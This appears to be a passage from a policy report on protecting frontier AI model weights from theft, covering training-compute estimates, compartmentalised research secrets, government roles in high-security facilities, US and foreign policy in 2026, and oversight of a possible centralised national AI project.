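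A rival that steals the complete recipe for a model but not the weights still has to train the model. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 70 million chip-hours.

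| H100-equivalent chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 9 to 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 weeks |

If research ideas leak, isolating the weights would only delay a state with 100,000 good chips to spare. The state would need a month for training, plus time to collect the data and get the recipe working, which could be substantial. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for its V3 model, but that excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and RAND cites analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

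Even if research ideas leak, protecting the weights still matters against a terrorist group or a poorer state. Without enough chips, data and engineers, either could do little with the ideas except sell them to someone who has those resources. The weights would give either one a working model as soon as it found enough hardware to run it. Isolation therefore helps most against misuse by people who could never have trained the model themselves.

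The middle group may be growing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) treats Anthropic's figure as bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a fairly small cluster may be enough for anyone who has the methods. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

A thief who steals only the weights can use the model at once but can't build the next one, and so falls behind again as the developer improves its models. Stealing the weights also saves less money as training gets cheaper. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model that cost $140 million to train would cost about $9 million to match two years later. The thief must also pay to run the model, which is expensive if each answer needs a lot of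 computing power.

### When the stolen model can do research

This comparison changes if the stolen model can do AI research, the kind of theft Aschenbrenner feared most. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt to describe how research depends on both workers and chips:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

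Suppose the stolen model gives a rival ten times as much research labour, but running it takes half the chips the rival had been using for experiments. The rival's research would go about 2.6 times as fast (10^0.55 × 0.5^0.45). It could work out for itself many of the ideas the developer had kept secret, so it would no longer depend on stealing each new method. The exponents are rough guesses, but a developer close to automating its research has a strong reason to isolate the weights even if some of its methods have already leaked.

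### Protecting ideas without moving everyone

Moving the whole research staff into SCIF-like sites would block some ways of stealing ideas, including listening devices, stolen laptops and screens visible through windows. It wouldn't stop competitors from studying the product or making the same discovery, and it would do little to keep departing staff from taking ideas with them. It would also impose the strictest working conditions on everyone to protect secrets that might be worth stealing for only a few months.

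Keeping research secrets in separate compartments is a cheaper defence. Suppose a lab trains models ten times as efficiently as a rival state because of six equally valuable secrets. If the state has a 50 percent chance of getting each one, independently of the others, its chance of getting all six is under 2 percent. On average it would get three, which would make its training about 3.2 times as efficient. The lab would lose much of its advantage, but the state would still need about three times as much computing power to match it.

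RAND thinks companies could start working toward ISL3 now and can probably reach it while still operating much like ordinary businesses. ISL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, so a determined state would still get some of the ideas. But it might protect more of them than a more secure building that opens in 2029, because nobody can take back the methods that leak before then.

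## Whether governments must build or run the facilities

An AI company can divide its research into compartments, cap outgoing data and put up a shielded building without anyone's permission. But it can't buy everything it needs to resist a capable state, because governments reserve some of those things for themselves. Plans for SL5 therefore usually include a role for the government, though they differ on how large it should be. The most ambitious would have the state own the building.

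### What a company can't get on its own

| What the lab needs | Why it can't get it alone | What a government could do without owning the site |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF accreditation | The government accredits rooms only for classified work it sponsors | Give the lab a classified contract |
| Security clearances | An agency has to sponsor each applicant | Sponsor key staff, or check names against intelligence files |
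| NSA-certified encryptors | The NSA controls who may hold them | Lend them under a contract |
| Intelligence on threats | It comes from spying and intercepted messages | Brief cleared staff |
| Armed protection | Private guards have limited legal powers and may not jam or shoot down drones | Station police or troops nearby |
| Tests by state-level attackers | Commercial testers lack a state's zero-days and legal cover | Send its own hackers and break-in specialists |

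Intelligence may be the hardest of these to replace. If the NSA learns that a foreign service has recruited a technician at a data centre, the company's logs may show nothing unusual until the technician acts. The agency can share the details only if someone at the company has a clearance. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's Sella Nevo proposed regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems, faster clearances for key people in the industry, and a clear way for employees to report suspicious approaches. He also wanted the government to release some of its technology for resisting tampering and containing emissions, which it has sometimes declined to share.

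Nevo proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and employee logins. The agencies would have a reason to hold back, because once a company fixes a flaw that the testers used and tells the software's maker, the agency may no longer be able to use it against foreign targets. Testers could save their best flaws by starting from inside the network, but that would leave the outer defences untested.

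Privately owned nuclear power plants show how much security a company can provide under government rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires their owners to screen staff, with FBI criminal-record checks, and to employ armed guards. It stages mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years. Nevo cites the commission as a precedent for the legal changes that screening AI staff might require. But the commission's rules don't require owners to defend a plant against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. A foreign government is the main adversary for an AI lab at SL5, so the lab would still depend on the state for part of its defence.

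### From advice to ownership

| Arrangement | Who owns the site | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | Company | Offers intelligence, vetting, tests and advice |
| Critical-infrastructure status | Company | Names a lead agency and makes more federal help available |
| Binding standards | Company | Sets the rules and inspects the site |
| Government-owned, company-run | State | Pays for the site and guards it |
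| Single national project | State | Also directs the research |

Voluntary help is already US policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies by 3 October. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint attack tests, vetting, and the physical security of data centres. Together, these are most of what a lab can't get alone. Companies can refuse, and the memorandum doesn't guarantee them any particular kind of help.

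Some groups want AI to become an official critical-infrastructure sector, like energy or water. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises a proposal by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation to create such a sector and put the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of it. Choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centres the 17th such sector and adding federal baselines for physical and cyber security. Sector status by itself mainly gives companies access to help, so any pressure to isolate weights would have to come from the baselines.

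*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further by proposing that federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, much as they sort nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards each level requires. Examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do at the largest banks. This system could require isolation at the top level and exempt ordinary products. It would also remove the conflict of interest in the draft SL5 standard, which lets a company decide which of its own models are covered.

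In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the federal government should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who can quickly order agencies to sponsor clearances, share intelligence and run tests. But Congress would have to fund new buildings, and the next president can cancel an order. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights.

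### Nevo's programme

In a 2025 essay, Nevo doubts that anyone will build a highly secure AI data centre without government support. Competition discourages a lab from paying for one alone, and the lab would suffer only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state planted a back door to use in a future war, the lab's profits would be unaffected until the war came. Nevo proposes that the National Security Council and the White House science office coordinate the work over two to three years. The programme for buildings has three stages.

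1. The Defense and Energy departments and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, study whether SL5 is feasible. They check whether existing sites can be upgraded, what a new building would require, which legal powers the government has and who would operate the site.
2. The Defense or Energy department sets up small pilot sites that run finished models but don't carry out large training runs. Staff use them to test equipment and learn the procedures, and government clients use them for sensitive work.
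3. One of the two departments leads the construction of full-scale sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government owns them and operates them in partnership with companies, much as it does at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilot facilities would also provide an emergency home for a model found to be critical only after training. They could be quite small. Each copy of a 2 TB model needs seven B300 chips to store it, so ten racks of 72 chips each could hold about 100 copies, or fewer once memory is set aside for running the model. That is far too few to serve the public but enough for a modest research programme.

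Tens of billions of dollars would buy only one or two full-scale sites the size of OpenAI's Abilene campus, which has cost an estimated $31 billion without any special shielding. Government projects also move more slowly than the industry's. If a site took three years to approve and build, and the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, the record would grow about 35-fold over those three years. That pace probably can't last, but a government site could easily be too small for the best models by the time it opened.

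State ownership doesn't make a site secure either. In 2016 a CIA employee copied the agency's hacking tools from a closed internal network. The CIA's own reviewers could only estimate the loss at between 180 GB and 34 TB, because nobody was monitoring what users did on the network. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material, and the reviewers admitted that the agency might never have known if a foreign state had taken it and kept it secret. Even the low estimate of 180 GB is close to the 250 GB that a one-terabyte model takes up when compressed.

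The government has to supply certain services, but it doesn't have to own the building. Ownership makes more sense if the work is classified, or if no company will pay for a secure site before the need is certain. Nevo's pilots fit the second case well and would cost little compared with the third stage.

### What US policy requires in December 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists among the agency's tasks. The plan listed these standards under data centres for military and intelligence use, so the proposal was not mainly about how private labs store their own weights.

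CAISI is still working on the standard. CAISI's Bennett Tomlinson presented a framework for it at the July workshop, according to NIST's programme, and co-wrote NIST's draft on the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson say private companies may use or ignore that draft. Any SCIF-like requirement would belong in the related project on buildings and staff, which doesn't appear to have published a draft yet. CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government.

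Voluntary guidance can become compulsory. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that federal contracts already require companies to follow some earlier NIST publications, and says this guidance may become a contract requirement too. Such a requirement would protect models that a company runs for the government, but it might not cover the research machines that hold the company's unreleased weights.

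President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers access to models before their release. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides this based on the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. The government's access is subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, but the order doesn't specify how developers should store their own weights.

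Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to the framework at the White House on 4 August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework was still secret by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

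NSPM-11 also ordered a roadmap for the government's own computing, including AI sites with "appropriate high security requirements". These sites would serve defence and intelligence agencies, and the memorandum doesn't offer them to private labs for storing their weights. Officials had until 3 September to write the roadmap, but the White House doesn't appear to have published it.

No public US rule requires a private developer to isolate its weights. The unpublished framework or the memorandum's classified annex could contain such a requirement, although a secret requirement would be surprising in a voluntary scheme. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but lets them choose the method.

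The US government can still act forcefully without a standing rule. In June, it took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Pressure for firmer rules is also growing. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a discussion draft of a bill that would set out security testing for frontier models.

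### Other countries

The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice that explains this duty calls for protection against at least outside criminals and insiders but lets the developer choose how to provide it, so a developer could comply while keeping the weights on a connected network.

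In Britain, the University of Bristol has been applying the national cybersecurity centre's general assessment framework to an AI supercomputer, judging by a talk title in NIST's programme. The framework describes results an organisation should achieve and doesn't prescribe an air gap. China's rules for its own labs are harder to check from outside. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests they worry more about people than buildings.

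### Objections to classified AI work

A government that runs the site will probably classify much of what happens inside. Outside researchers then can't test the models, repeat the safety experiments or warn the public about a failure. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living downwind learned of it only in 1986. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

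Supporters of secure facilities can answer that isolation and classification are separate choices. A private lab could keep its weights in a SCIF-like building and still publish its safety results or invite vetted outside testers. Private labs also already withhold a lot of information, as METR found when Anthropic removed evidence from its November assessment. These answers are good for a company-owned site but weaker for a state-run one, where an employee who tells the public about a danger may go to prison.

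Classified work would also shut out allied governments and many foreign researchers. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, but in 1946 Congress stopped almost all sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Allies that lose access to American AI might likewise start their own projects, which would create more sets of weights to steal. But sharing secrets with an ally means relying on its vetting, and Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy.

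Other critics worry most about who would control the resulting AI. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compared a single Western AGI project with several competing ones, and thought a single project would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden explained that someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group with exclusive access to the best systems would need far fewer willing people. Secrecy increases the danger because fewer outsiders would notice in time.

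NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly change an AI system that US forces depend on. The White House presents this as protecting the chain of command, and an elected president has a better claim to direct the armed forces than a company's chief executive does. But the requirement also removes a company's power to stop an unlawful use. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Leaving AI in private hands doesn't solve the problem of exclusive access either, because a few executives would then have it.

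A national project might also speed up the race it was meant to win. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A huge, heavily guarded campus for such a programme would be easy to see from a satellite. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against this kind of project because China would notice it and might respond with sabotage or a project of its own.

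Better security could also slow a race. A leading lab that expects a rival to steal each new model has little reason to pause for safety work, since it could lose its lead at any time. Whether security has this effect depends largely on what the government announces. Pilot sites and stronger protection for private labs look defensive, while a state project to build superintelligence looks like an attempt to dominate everyone else, even if the physical security is the same.

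### Checks on a centralised project

If a government did run such a project, it could divide control of the weights so that no office could use them alone. The site would keep the weights encrypted and split the key into five parts, held by, say, the company, the department that owns the site, an independent safety board, a court and a congressional office. With a standard cryptographic method, any three parts can be enough to rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing about it. This would stop a minister or a general from secretly loading the model somewhere else. It wouldn't limit what people do with a model that is already running, so the overseers would also need records of its use that the operators can't edit.

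Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that no one group can use abilities the others lack. They also wanted independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person. Both measures conflict somewhat with weight security, since each extra institution adds people whom a foreign service could recruit. Giving the institutions and experts access through a narrow link, without a copy of the weights, would reduce that conflict.

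The US nuclear weapons programme offers some examples of how to oversee secret work. The government founded Lawrence Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and the two laboratories review each other's work, so classified designs still face expert criticism. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, inspects secret sites independently of the Energy Department and publishes most of its recommendations. From 1946 a joint committee of Congress had a legal right to know what the atomic programme was doing.

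All of these checks came after the wartime project had built and used the bomb. Very few members of Congress knew what they were funding, and Harry Truman got his first full briefing in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. An AI project that expected to succeed within a few years would need its overseers cleared, staffed and on site when the first machines arrived.
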